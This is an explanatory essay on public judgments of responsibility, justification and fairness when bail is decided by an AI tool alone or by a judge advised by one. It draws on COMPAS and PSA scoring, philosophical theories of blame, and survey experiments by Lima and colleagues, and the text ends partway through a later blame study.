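# How people judge bail decisions made by AI alone and by a human judge advised by AI

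## How a bail decision is made and where AI can enter it

A bail decision determines whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. It comes soon after the arrest, before any court has found the defendant guilty. In parts of the United States, a computer program scores the defendant's risk, and a judge sees the score before deciding. The judge is then an advised judge, or a "human in the loop". A court could also let the program's output stand as the decision without a human approving it first, which would make the program an AI judge, but this remains largely hypothetical for bail. Researchers have asked members of the public whom they would hold responsible under each arrangement, what justification they would demand, how carefully they think the case was examined and how fair they find the procedure.

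### What the judge has to decide

Rules differ from state to state, but federal law has the usual structure. Under the United States Code's chapter *Release and Detention Pending Judicial Proceedings* (2024), the judge starts from release on a promise to return. If that promise would not reasonably assure that the defendant comes back to court, or if release would endanger someone, the judge looks for the least restrictive conditions that would be sufficient, such as a curfew, regular reporting or an order to stay away from a witness. The judge may order detention only after a hearing, on finding that no combination of conditions would be sufficient. For some serious charges, the law presumes this unless the defendant rebuts it. APPR (Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research), an American initiative that publishes guidance for courts, quotes the Supreme Court's principle that "liberty is the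 norm" before trial.

These rules address the risks that a defendant may fail to appear in court or commit a new crime while free. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia presented both risks to survey participants through the story of John Smith, a 25-year-old whom police caught with four pounds of marijuana in his car. They added that the law names the two risks without dictating how to assess them, and a scoring program can provide a method.

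The judge's prediction can be wrong in two ways. The judge may release someone who then harms a victim or disappears, or jail someone who would have come to court and hurt nobody. Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019), in *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, point out that a mistaken release harms future victims, while a mistaken detention harms the defendant and burdens the state that runs the jail. A mistaken release is also easier to detect, because a released defendant who is arrested again leaves a police record. A jailed defendant has no chance to show that release would have gone well, so the records don't show whether the detention was needed.

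### From a criminal record to a recommendation

A risk assessment tool uses statistics to turn facts about a defendant into a score. The Public Safety Assessment, or PSA, is one of the best known. According to APPR's *How the PSA Works*, it uses nine factors, including age at arrest, pending charges, past convictions and missed hearings. It produces two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest, and a flag for the risk of a violent offence.

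The PSA's missed-court score is simple enough to calculate by hand. In the point table of APPR's *How the PSA Works* (2020), a pending charge adds one point, an earlier conviction adds one, and a single missed hearing in the past two years adds two. A defendant with all three has four points, which convert to a score of 4. A second missed hearing in those two years would raise the total to six points and the score to 5.

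COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial family of such scales, and the tool behind much of the research on bail. Stanford Law School's *COMPAS PRRS II Factsheet* (2019) describes one of its pretrial versions. Eight inputs go in, including past failures to appear, jail sentences longer than 30 days, history of drug abuse, employment, and time spent in the neighbourhood. The program multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results to a constant:

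raw score = a + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₈x₈

The tool then converts the raw score to a scale of 1 to 10 by ranking it in tenths against a reference group. A 7 therefore shows where the defendant ranks in that group and does not mean a 70% chance of trouble. This version also counts a missed hearing and a new felony arrest as the same outcome, so a judge can't tell from the score which one to expect. The difference matters because a text message before the hearing may help a forgetful defendant but does little about a dangerous one.

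Northpointe (now Equivant), the company that built the scale, fitted it to 2,831 felony defendants in one Michigan county, all of whom had been free before trial. Like judges, the company therefore had no data on how people who stayed in jail would have behaved if released. Stanford Law School reports the scale's accuracy as an area under the curve of 0.673, after a correction for overfitting. This means that the scale would rate a randomly chosen defendant who failed as riskier than a randomly chosen one who did not about 67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

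To turn a score into advice, someone must decide which scores are too high for release. *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judges (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), stresses that statistics cannot settle where to set this threshold. Lowering it means jailing more people who would have done no harm, while raising it means releasing more people who will do harm. The right balance depends on how bad one thinks each error is.

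Courts differ on whether to tie risk scores to detention. APPR's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* tells local officials to draw up a grid that matches pairs of PSA scores to levels of supervision. The guide leaves detention out of the grid because a judge must first decide on release under the law, and it treats each level as a starting point that the judge may change. The City of New Orleans's framework, by contrast, links its highest risk level to a detention hearing. How much a high score proves is debatable, since defendants with the worst missed-court score still have a 65% likelihood of appearing, according to the *Sample Release Matrix, using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA)* from Calaveras County, California.

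In the main survey experiment on responsibility for bail, *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021), Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha took real COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, and labelled 1 to 5 "grant bail" and 6 to 10 "deny bail". This cruder rule gives participants a clear yes or no, but it differs from how the developer interprets the scores. Northpointe's *Measurement and Treatment Implications of COMPAS Core Scales* (2009) puts 5 to 7 at medium risk and 8 or above at high risk on the COMPAS scale for failure to appear. A defendant who scores 7 on that scale is therefore medium risk to Northpointe, but would be denied bail under the experiment's rule.

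In most of these studies, "AI" means a score of this kind. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find that most tools in use rely on older statistical methods rather than modern machine learning. Current language models can also write out reasons for a decision. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4o, the most advanced language model when they began, decide a simulated war crimes appeal. It applied the precedent correctly and wrote short opinions that they thought any lawyer would find coherent.

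### One defendant with a score of 7

Suppose the police arrest a man named Weller for stealing a car. He once served 60 days in jail, moved to the county four months ago and works part time. Last year he missed a hearing because he was in hospital, and he has a discharge letter to prove it. COMPAS counts the missed hearing but has no field for the letter. It gives him a score of 7, and the court uses the experiment's cut-off.

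In the simplest arrangement, a judge decides alone and never sees the score. Weller's lawyer hands over the letter, the prosecutor brings up the jail sentence, and the judge might release him on condition that he reports every week. The judge can change the decision until signing it, and a higher court may change it later. The judge is also clearly the person Weller can ask for reasons. A federal judge who orders detention must put the findings of fact and the reasons in writing.

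When AI advises the judge, the hearing is the same, but the file also contains the score and the words "deny bail". The judge can still release Weller. A decision to depart from the recommendation is called an override, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe override rates in practice as high. The letter is a good ground for an override because it is the sort of fact that is available to the judge but not to the tool. The same review notes that judges also pick up things that mislead them, such as a defendant's demeanour or their own fatigue. But people outside the courtroom now affect the outcome too. If the officials who set the cut-off had placed it between 7 and 8, the same score would have produced a recommendation to grant bail. A clerk who typed in the wrong number of missed hearings could have changed the score itself. The judge must still give Weller reasons for the order. If the reason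 is that the score was high, though, Weller would have to ask the company how it was calculated, and Equivant told Stanford Law School that it gives the weights only to licensed users and stakeholders.

The judge's part can shrink much further without any change in the judge's formal powers. If the court's software drafts the order from the score, a judge with forty cases that morning might read only the first line and sign. Formally, this is still a judge advised by AI, who could refuse to sign and from whom Weller could demand reasons. But the letter can help him only if the judge opens the file, and a judge who hasn't opened it can give little reason beyond the score. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments that included this situation. According to NJB's announcement of the work, *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness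 Gap*, some participants read about a judge who reviewed the case thoroughly and others about one who reviewed it briefly. The worry behind the comparison is human-washing, in which a human review that changes little makes a flawed automated process look legitimate.

An AI judge's decision takes effect without a human judge's signature. Weller's score of 7 is above the cut-off, so he stays in jail, and nobody in the courtroom can change that. People can influence the outcome beforehand, when they choose the tool, fit its weights and set the cut-off, or afterwards, if the rules let Weller challenge it before a human court. It is harder to say who can give him reasons for the decision. The court's administrators can explain why they adopted the program, and the developer can explain how it works, but neither considered whether Weller in particular should be in jail. If the program is a published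 table of points, he can work out that he would have been released if he hadn't missed the hearing, which is more than some human judges would tell him. If the weights are secret, he knows only his score.

### What survey participants see, and what "scrutiny" means

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues point out that courts that use an AI tool also differ from courts that do not in their laws, judges and defendants. Comparing real courts is therefore a poor way to find out what difference the tool makes, so most of the evidence about public opinion comes from vignette experiments. In these, people read and rate short descriptions of a case, and the researchers vary the details at random. In the John Smith story, for example, some participants read that experienced judges make the bail decisions, and others read that an algorithm using advanced statistics does. Both versions describe the decisions as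 having a very high degree of accuracy. Because chance alone determines who reads which version, any difference in average ratings beyond sampling error must come from the wording.

Lima and colleagues gave each participant eight cases instead of one, so that everyone saw every combination of human or AI, bail granted or denied, and new crime or none. Such designs are good at isolating a cause but less realistic, because participants risk nothing and have only a few lines of information. The promise of accuracy in John Smith's case also removes a doubt that many people would have about a real algorithm or judge.

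"Scrutiny" can mean how far a decision-maker should have to answer for a decision, or how well someone studied the file. Lima and colleagues mean the first when they write that people could hold an AI judge to the same level of scrutiny as a human one. They asked how far people agreed that the human or the AI program "should justify" its advice or decision. That statement is about what should happen after the decision, so someone can agree with it without having a view on how well anyone studied the file.

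Scrutiny of the case refers to what participants believe the decision-maker did before deciding. Chen and colleagues measured it in the *Robot Court* study with an item called thoroughness, which asked participants to rate from 1 to 7 whether the decision-maker had considered all the relevant facts. The two ratings can easily differ. A participant who reads about Weller and the AI judge may think that the program should give him a full explanation because it considered so little of his situation. Another may feel no need to question a human judge because they assume a judge will have read everything.

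That assumption may be false, and neither rating would show it. Measuring how much checking takes place requires facts about the court, such as whether the judge opened the file, how long the judge spent on it, and whether the hospital letter came up. In a vignette, the researchers stipulate these facts or leave them out. In a real court, even the final order is weak evidence of them, because a judge who reads every page and agrees with the score signs the same order as one who follows the score without reading anything. An override shows that the judge was willing to depart from the advice, but the judge may have done so on a hunch rather than after careful reading.

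## Theories of who is responsible when a machine decides

A judge who decides bail alone controls the decision, can explain it, and would be blamed for a mistake. A scoring program can separate these roles. Philosophers and legal scholars disagree about who should then answer for the result, while psychologists have theories about whom people will blame and what they will consider fair. An opinion survey can show whether the public shares the standards of a theory of what is just, but it cannot refute the theory.

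### The responsibility gap

Lima and colleagues trace two conditions of responsibility, control and foresight, to Aristotle, who held that responsible agents must act freely and understand what they are doing. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that when a machine can learn, there may be nobody who meets both conditions for what it does.

With an ordinary product, someone is usually responsible for the harm it causes. The maker specifies how the product will behave, and the person who uses it accepts responsibility for what follows. If you burn down your house with a candle, you are at fault, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible because you had no reason to expect the explosion and no way to control it.

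Matthias describes an office lift that learns from the building's traffic. One day it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and he misses an important meeting. The building's staff gave no command that caused the delay. The manufacturer supplied a suitable learning method, but the lift has since changed its own settings, and the manufacturer could not have predicted what it would do that morning. If the lift uses a neural network, engineers cannot look up what it has learned and can only test how it behaves. Some errors are also unavoidable, because the lift learns by trial and error. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over such a machine to be justly responsible for what it does, and calls this the responsibility gap.

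Today's bail tools fit the argument poorly, because the PSA and COMPAS use formulas that do not change themselves from one defendant to the next. Their developers cannot foresee which defendants the tools will misjudge, but they can estimate how many. Matthias does not accept a known error rate as an answer, because it does not guarantee the result in any individual case. He discusses a program for diagnosing lung cancer whose makers accepted extra false alarms to miss fewer cancers, and he thinks it would be unjust to blame the programmer for a false alarm if everyone knew the program's limits. His reasoning seems less convincing for bail, where officials choose the balance of errors when they set the cut-off, and defendants like Weller spend the time in jail. The responsibility gap would be wider if the AI judge were a large neural network, such as a language model, because nobody could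 read the grounds for a decision from its weights.

Matthias also considers having a human expert check every output and take responsibility for it. He calls this the trivial solution and sets it aside because the diagnostic program in his example is meant for places that have no expert. Bail courts have judges, so a judge advised by AI fits this solution. It closes the responsibility gap only if the judge has enough control and foresight to deserve the responsibility.

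### The retribution gap and who could take responsibility

Even where nobody deserves blame, people may want to punish someone. *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (Danaher, 2016) separates this problem from the question of who compensates the victim. A drunk driver who injures a pedestrian has caused the harm and deserves blame for it, so a court can order the driver to pay compensation and impose a prison sentence. A robot might cause the same injury without deserving blame. The law can still compensate the victim by making companies pay regardless of fault or by setting up an insurance fund. Punishment is harder because it is supposed to go to someone who deserves it.

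Danaher argues that people who suffer harm look for a culprit. He cites evidence that all human societies punish, and experiments in which people matched punishments to the offender's blameworthiness even though some of them said they cared more about deterrence. As machines do more, they will cause more harm. But a machine probably lacks the intentions and moral understanding that would make it deserve punishment, and its makers may have been neither malicious nor reckless. People will then want retribution but have no proper target for it. Danaher fears that they will pick a scapegoat or lose trust in the law.

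The responsibility gap should be narrower when an AI judge wrongly releases a defendant than when it wrongly jails one. A defendant who robs someone after release is an obvious culprit, even if the public is also angry with the court. When the AI jails a harmless defendant, there is no criminal to blame. But such mistakes rarely come to light, so people may seldom want to punish anyone for them.

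Some philosophers reply that people can close these gaps by taking responsibility in advance, with designers agreeing to answer for their systems and users for deploying them. Danaher examines a version modelled on the army, in which a company's senior managers answer for its robots as commanders do for their troops. Managers who know this beforehand have a reason to be careful, and punishing them later is less unfair. But he points out that the military rule has produced doubtful verdicts. After the Second World War, an American commission sentenced the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita to death for his soldiers' crimes, although communications had broken down and he was allegedly unaware of them. A strict rule might also discourage useful inventions, and it is hard to apply to a scattered network of developers with no clear hierarchy. This difficulty matters less in a court system, where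 identifiable officials buy the tool and set the cut-off.

Another reply is to hold the AI system responsible alongside the humans, much as the law holds corporations liable. According to Lima and colleagues, critics find this meaningless because a machine does not understand what it did or why anyone is angry. Danaher also doubts that it would satisfy the public. After the 2008 financial crisis, banks were fined, but people still demanded that individual bankers be punished.

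### Does the advised judge absorb the blame or escape it?

When AI advises a judge, the public can blame a human for the decision. Elish (2019) explains in *Moral Crumple Zones* why that human may get too much of the blame. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a human takes the blame for a system they barely control, which protects the technology's reputation.

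Her examples come from industrial accidents. During the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off pumps that would have helped to cool the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water in the steam generators, so the operators relied on readings from a different tank, which misled them. Aviation rules contain a similar bias. Regulators count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. When the handover fails, as it did before Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009, only the pilot can officially have failed. Yet research has long shown that people who mostly watch a machine lose attention and skill.

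A judge who has approved forty scores in a morning is in a similar position. If a defendant with a low score kills someone, reporters can find the judge's name on the order, while the people who fitted the model's weights stay anonymous. But a judge has more control than a pilot in a stalling aircraft, because the judge can open the file, question the lawyers or postpone the decision. Elish does not expect the operator to become a crumple zone in every accident. In the 1980s, a software error in the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians could not see the malfunction, and investigators had traced it to the manufacturer by the time the public heard of it. People are more likely to blame the operator soon after a highly publicised event, and a mistaken release is much more likely to get that publicity than a mistaken detention.

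Other scholars expect the machine to act as a liability shield that protects the judge from blame. *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, 2024) quotes the law professor Harry Surden making this argument. Surden imagines a judge who releases a defendant despite a high risk score. If the defendant then commits a crime, critics can point to a precise number that the judge ignored. Following the score would have been safer for the judge, who could have cited it as a justification. Surden objects that the number looks more precise than it is, and that accountability moves from the judge to the system and from the public sector to the company that owns the software.

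Surden's example involves a high score, where the incentive to follow the score is strongest. A judge who jails Weller after a score of 7 can cite the number and will probably never face proof of a mistake. After a score of 2, the judge could cite the number to defend a release, but jailing the defendant would still prevent any crime that might embarrass the judge. Surden's reasoning therefore implies that judges have more reason to follow harsh advice than lenient advice.

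Ozer and colleagues drew on this literature to predict that a judge who makes a mistake by following an algorithm's advice would get less blame than one who makes the same mistake alone, and that a judge who makes it after rejecting correct advice would get more. They expected advice from a trained official to protect the judge from blame about as much as an algorithm's, and advice from both to protect the judge most. They also noted that these predictions could be wrong, because the public might treat an algorithm like any other expert adviser, or think that a judge who defers to it has neglected the duty to judge.

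The shield and the crumple zone could both exist at once. An advised judge might get less blame than an unaided judge, which is the shield, but still more than their limited control would justify, which is the crumple zone. To test the shield, researchers can compare how much people blame advised and unaided judges who make the same mistake. To test the crumple zone, they need to vary how much control the judge has and see whether people blame the judge less when the judge has less control.

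A person can deliberately avoid explaining a decision by attributing it to someone else. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2019), in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, call this agency laundering. In their example, a head of department wants to abolish a subject without facing its supporters. She appoints a committee that she knows will vote to abolish it, presents the committee as neutral, and tells the critics that the committee decided. She is responsible for the decision, but she hides her role by giving the committee a part in causing it and making the committee seem reliable. Even if abolishing the subject was a good idea, this is wrong because she avoids having to explain herself.

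A court could do the same with COMPAS. Rubel and colleagues imagine a judge who thinks carefully about a sentence but writes only that the court agrees with the COMPAS report. The sentence might be right, but the defendant would not learn the judge's reasons. They contrast this with the Wisconsin case of Eric Loomis, whose judge mentioned the COMPAS score but also cited Loomis's conduct and record. The state's supreme court approved because those factors independently supported the sentence. Rubel and colleagues accept that the judge may have been rationalising a conclusion that came from the score, but they do not count the case as laundering. They add that a company that sold a poorly tested machine can use the responsibility gap as an excuse, by claiming that nobody could have foreseen what the machine would learn.

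When an AI decides bail alone, there is no human judge to attract or deflect blame. Elish's discussion of Google's driverless cars suggests that blame might instead fall on the nearest person. Public reports attributed nearly all of the cars' accidents to other drivers, although the cars' unusual caution may have contributed to the many rear-end collisions. In a bail court, the nearest person might be the clerk who typed in Weller's record. Agency laundering would shift blame away from the officials who adopted the program and set its cut-off.

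### How people arrive at blame

The psychologists Bertram Malle, Steve Guglielmo and Andrew Monroe give a more detailed account in *A Theory of Blame* (2014). According to their Path Model of Blame, people first notice an event that violates a norm, then ask whether an agent caused it and, if so, whether the agent acted intentionally. Blame for an intentional act depends on the agent's reasons, and a good enough reason can remove most of it. If the act was unintentional, people ask whether the agent had an obligation to prevent the event, and then whether the agent could have prevented it, which includes being able to foresee it. If the agent lacked either the obligation or the ability, people assign little blame.

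Suppose an advised judge releases Weller and he steals another car. The judge caused the release but did not intend the theft, so people will consider the judge's obligation and capacity to prevent it. The judge clearly has an obligation to consider the danger to others. The score affects how capable the judge seems of preventing the theft, which gives Surden's argument a psychological mechanism. A 7 in the file makes the theft look foreseeable, whereas a 2 would have made it look like bad luck.

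If the judge jails Weller instead, and people later learn that he would have come to court, they will be judging an intentional act, so their blame will depend on whether they think the judge had a good reason. Some may accept the high score as one. Others may think the judge should have read the hospital letter, and blame the judge more for relying on the score. The same advice can therefore reduce or increase blame for the judge, depending on which mistake occurred and what people think a judge's job is.

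Whom people hold responsible for an AI judge's decision depends largely on whether they see the program as an agent. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* cites Malle and the roboticist Matthias Scheutz for the view that a robot would show choice and intentional action if it gathered information and used it to pursue goals. A fixed formula like that of COMPAS hardly fits that description, but Ozer and colleagues cite research suggesting that the public sees intention in algorithms anyway. People who see intention may ask for the program's reasons and blame it if those reasons are poor. Others will ask who had both the duty and the ability to prevent the mistake. This leads them to the officials, who could have chosen another cut-off or let a human consider the letter. Lima and colleagues mention a finding that complicates this split: when people look for an intentional culprit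 and fail to find one, they begin to attribute intentions to other things.

### What makes a procedure seem fair

People judge procedures even when nothing has gone wrong. Procedural justice theory, which Allan Lind and Tom Tyler helped develop, holds that people care about how an authority reaches a decision as well as whether they win. Chen and colleagues cite Tyler's finding that people obey the law partly because they see it as fair. Two important elements of a fair procedure are voice, the chance to tell one's side before the decision, and justification, the reasons that let the losing party see that the authority considered what they said.

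Legal theorists have made similar arguments. Lon Fuller thought a court's judgment is distinctive because it lets the affected person present evidence and reasoned arguments. On his view, a machine that cannot respond to reasons cannot really judge a case. Jeremy Waldron holds that hearing people in this way respects them, because it treats them as having their own perspective on how the law applies to them. These arguments concern what courts owe defendants, and some lawyers go on to defend a right to a human decision. The public might also think an AI judge fails to give defendants this hearing and respect.

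The theory's prediction depends on why voice matters. On an instrumental account, people value a hearing because it may change the result. A hearing before an AI judge should then seem worthwhile if the program can use what Weller says about his hospital stay, and pointless if the program has no place to enter it. Lind and Tyler gave more weight to what people learn from a hearing about their standing in the community. A program may be unable to give that recognition, however well it processes the letter. A judge advised by AI can offer both recognition and a chance to change the result, and people may assume the judge has done so even after a glance at the file, an assumption that would make human-washing work.

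The table lists predictions from these theories that surveys and court records can test. The predictions from the philosophical theories assume that the public shares the philosophers' standards. "Justification" here means answerability, the extent to which people think someone owes an explanation for the decision.

| Theory | Blame: advised judge | Blame: AI judge | Demanded justification | Fairness |
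|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility and retribution gaps | Falls on the judge to the extent that the judge had control and foresight | People want to blame someone, but find no deserving target | Clear demand on an advised judge; unclear whom to ask about an AI judge | No direct prediction |
| Moral crumple zone | Judge gets more than their control warrants | Falls on the nearest human, such as a clerk | Falls on the advised judge or, with an AI judge, the nearest human | No direct prediction |
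| Liability shield and agency laundering | Lower for following the score, higher for rejecting it | Officials escape part of it by pointing to the program | Weaker demand on the advised judge, or on the officials behind an AI judge | No direct prediction |
| Path Model of Blame | Depends on foreseeability after a mistaken release, and on reasons after a mistaken detention | Falls on the program if people see it as an agent, otherwise on officials | Strongest where people see an intentional choice, by a judge or a program | No direct prediction |
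| Procedural justice theory | No direct prediction | No direct prediction | People want reasons under both arrangements | Higher for an advised judge who seems to listen and explain; lower for an AI judge, though a hearing and reasons may help |

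## Survey experiments on responsibility for AI bail advice and AI bail decisions

Lima and colleagues ran the main survey experiments on who is responsible for a bail decision. They recruited US residents through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and randomly assigned each person to one of two studies. In the adviser study, a human judge made every decision after hearing from either an AI program or a second judge. In the decision-maker study, either an AI program or a human judge decided the case. After the researchers removed people who failed the attention checks, 200 participants remained in the adviser study and 194 in the decision-maker study.

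### How the bail experiments worked

The researchers drew 100 cases at random from the records of 7,214 people whom COMPAS had scored in Broward County in 2013 and 2014. They balanced the sample by COMPAS's recommendation and by whether the defendant committed a new crime within two years. One defendant was a 27-year-old man accused of causing less than $1,000 of damage, a misdemeanour. In one version of his case, the AI program advised the judge to grant bail, the judge did so, and the man reoffended.

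Each participant saw eight cases, four with a human in the role under study and four with an AI program. After each case, they rated their agreement with a series of statements from -3 ("strongly disagree") to 3 ("strongly agree"). All the statements were about the adviser in the adviser study and about the decision-maker in the decision-maker study. The instructions asked participants to rate the AI program itself, which should have discouraged them from answering about its developer.

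The statements covered eight notions of responsibility from philosophy and psychology. Some participants saw versions about preventing crime, as in the table below, and others saw versions about protecting the defendant's rights.

| Notion | Meaning | Statement about an AI program |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The job belongs to the agent | "It is the AI program's task to prevent further offenses." |
| Authority | The agent is in charge | "The AI program has the authority to prevent further offenses." |
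| Power | The agent has the necessary ability | "The AI program has the skills needed to prevent further offenses." |
| Obligation | The agent must see that the goal is achieved, even if others do the work | "The AI program should ensure that no further offense is committed." |
| Answerability | The agent owes others its reasons | "The AI program should justify their decision." |
| Cause | The agent's decision brought about the outcome | "The AI program's decision led to the occurrence of the reoffense." |
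| Blame or praise | The agent deserves criticism or credit for the outcome | "The AI program should be blamed for the failure to prevent the reoffense." |
| Liability | The agent must make up for the harm | "The AI program should compensate those harmed by the reoffense." |

Some of these statements make sense only after certain outcomes, so participants saw either the blame or the praise version depending on the case. Depending on the wording they were assigned, they saw the liability statement only when the defendant had reoffended or only when a defendant without bail had not reoffended. The researchers also interviewed six people while they filled in a draft of the survey and reworded statements so people would understand them as intended.

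The participants were younger and more liberal than the American public. About two thirds were under 35, and 59% of those in the adviser study and 58% in the decision-maker study called themselves liberal, compared with 33% of the public. Random assignment still allows a fair comparison between humans and AI within this group, but an older or more conservative sample might give different ratings.

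### Humans got more duties but about the same blame

The next table shows how much higher participants rated humans than AI programs on each notion. A negative number means they rated the AI higher. A difference counts as significant if one at least that large would occur in fewer than 5% of samples when the true difference is zero.

| Notion | Human adviser minus AI adviser | Human decision-maker minus AI decision-maker |
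|---|---|---|
| Authority | 0.753 (significant) | 0.885 (significant) |
| Power | 0.649 (significant) | 0.799 (significant) |
| Task | 0.334 (significant) | 0.282 (significant) |
| Obligation | 0.279 (significant) | 0.206 (significant) |
| Answerability | 0.168 (significant) | -0.023 |
| Cause | 0.115 | 0.086 |
| Blame | 0.107 | 0.026 |
| Liability | 0.122 | -0.054 |
| Praise | 0.128 | 0.461 (significant) |

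Participants saw humans as more in charge than AI programs and better able to do the work. They also assigned humans more of the task and a stronger obligation to make sure it was done, but these differences were smaller. Lima and colleagues suggest that people are less willing to give AI programs the job because they do not think the programs have the abilities that such serious decisions require.

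The researchers detected no difference between humans and AI in ratings of cause, blame and liability. They explain the similar blame by the similar ratings for cause, an early step in the Path Model of Blame. But participants also rated humans as having more duty and more ability to prevent harm, which in that model should lead to more blame for humans. Participants may have blamed whoever seemed to have caused the outcome without going through the model's later steps.

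Participants gave blame and liability the lowest ratings of all the notions, for both humans and AI. For liability, the researchers point out that at least 21 American states do not compensate people who were wrongly imprisoned, so participants may not expect compensation for a wrongly jailed defendant. When a released defendant commits a crime, participants may think that others, such as the court or the government, should pay.

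Among the notions of responsibility for past outcomes, only praise differed clearly between humans and AI, and only for decision-makers. The researchers suggest that a human judge earns more credit than a human adviser because the judge controls the result. People may also see little point in praising a program, since praise is partly meant to encourage good behavior in the future. By the same reasoning, blaming a program would be pointless, yet participants blamed AI and human judges about equally. The researchers attribute this to a strong human impulse to blame someone for harm.

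Other features of the cases often mattered more than whether the agent was human. Participants blamed decision-makers 1.13 points less for denying bail than for granting it, and advisers 0.88 points less. Some of the defendants denied bail went on to commit a new crime, which makes the denial look right, so this difference doesn't show that people forgive a mistaken detention more easily than a mistaken release. The wording also had a large effect. Participants gave decision-makers 1.05 points more authority to protect a defendant's rights than to prevent further crimes. A judge can directly keep someone out of jail, but preventing crime also depends on the police and the defendant's choices.

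### Do people demand the same justification from an AI judge?

Answerability received the highest ratings in both studies. Ratings for task, authority, power and obligation tended to rise and fall together, as did those for cause, blame, praise and liability, but answerability belonged to neither group. A participant could therefore want reasons from a program without thinking it deserved blame or was fit for the job.

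Lima and colleagues conclude from these ratings that an AI judge "could be held at the same level of scrutiny" as a human one. Their evidence is that the gap of -0.023 in the decision-maker study was not significant. But a non-significant result does not show that two ratings are equal, because a study with an imprecise estimate can miss a real difference. To support a claim of equality, the researchers would have to decide how small a gap is negligible and then show that the data rule out a larger one.

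That requires the standard error, which measures how much an estimate would typically vary from one sample to the next. The table of results in the Lima and colleagues paper gives none, but its stars allow a rough calculation. The adviser gap of 0.168 has one star, which means that its p-value lies between 0.01 and 0.05. With the usual normal approximation, the estimate must then be between 1.96 and 2.58 standard errors from zero:

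0.168 / 2.58 = 0.065 and 0.168 / 1.96 = 0.086

The standard error of the adviser gap is therefore between about 0.065 and 0.086. The decision-maker gap has no star, so it is less than 1.96 standard errors from zero. This implies only that its standard error is more than 0.012.

The two studies used almost the same design and nearly the same number of people, so it is reasonable to assume they were about equally precise. On that assumption, the 95% confidence interval for the decision-maker gap would run from -0.15 to 0.10 at its narrowest and from -0.19 to 0.14 at its widest. The data would then rule out a gap of more than about 0.2 points in either direction, which is small on a scale six points wide. The researchers' conclusion may well be roughly right about how strongly this sample thought AI and human judges should justify their decisions, but it depends on a level of precision that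 they did not report.

The finding that humans and AI programs receive similar blame is less secure, because participants rated blame in only some of the cases. In the adviser study, the effect of a new crime on blame was -0.456, marked with two stars, which implies a standard error between 0.14 and 0.18. If the human-AI gap in blame was about as uncertain, the study could have failed to detect humans receiving around 0.4 points more blame than AI programs.

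It is also tempting to compare the studies with each other. People wanted slightly more justification from human advisers than from AI advisers, but not from human decision-makers compared with AI ones. This might suggest that a program loses its partial exemption from giving reasons once it makes the decision itself. The researchers did not test this formally, and one significant result beside one non-significant result does not show that the two differ. The relevant quantity is the difference between the gaps:

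0.168 - (-0.023) = 0.191

Because different people took part in each study, the standard error of this difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. It is at least 0.066, so the 95% interval is at least as wide as 0.06 to 0.32. The interval could be much wider, since the decision-maker gap's standard error has no known upper limit. If the studies were equally precise, the interval would run from 0.01 to 0.37 at its narrowest and from -0.05 to 0.43 at its widest. The published numbers therefore don't show whether the gap changes when AI moves from advising to deciding. Analysing the raw data from both studies in one model could show this.

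Even the adviser gap would not be statistically significant under a common correction for multiple tests. The researchers tested nine outcomes in each study and used the ordinary 5% threshold for all of them. The correction divides that threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to about 0.0056, and the adviser gap's p-value is above 0.01.

Even a more precise analysis could not compare an advised judge with an AI judge, because participants in the adviser study were not asked about the judge. If they had read about Weller, the man with a COMPAS score of 7, they would have rated whether COMPAS should justify its advice to deny bail, but not whether the judge who signed the order should justify jailing him. The survey can't show whether people demand more justification from a judge who follows a score than from a program that decides alone. They might demand more because the judge makes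 the final decision, or less because the score seems to provide a reason.

The judge in the adviser study also followed the advice every time. The researchers did this to keep the cases simple, and because their records did not contain the judges' real decisions. They acknowledge that some of the adviser's responsibility might move to the judge if the two disagreed. A judge who overrides a score has visibly made their own choice, and people may want reasons for it.

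The format may have made the ratings for humans and AI more alike. Each participant rated both kinds of agent on the same statement, one case after another, so someone who had just agreed that a human judge should justify a decision might have felt inconsistent saying the program need not. It is also easy to agree that anyone should justify a decision about a person's freedom. An experiment that showed each participant only one arrangement, and asked about everyone involved in it, would avoid the pressure to be consistent and include the advised judge.

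### Explanations do not change who gets the blame

Lima and colleagues treat the demand for justification as a reason to build AI systems that can explain their decisions. Some scholars also expect explanations to keep humans responsible for what their machines do. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha tested this in *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), which reports three experiments with 1,153 participants. None of the experiments concerned bail. In each, an AI system made a decision about a person called Taylor, and participants rated from 0 to 6 how much blame the system, its developer and its user deserved.

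In the first experiment, a software company used an AI system to reject Taylor's job application. Some participants read no explanation for the rejection, some read that Taylor lacked experience, and others read that the system had rejected her because she was a woman. The explanation about experience had no detectable effect on blame for anyone. Compared with no explanation, the discriminatory explanation raised average blame for the developer from 3.51 to 5.25 and for the company from 3.91 to 5.07. Average blame for the AI system was nearly unchanged (3.25 with no explanation and 3.18 with the discriminatory one).

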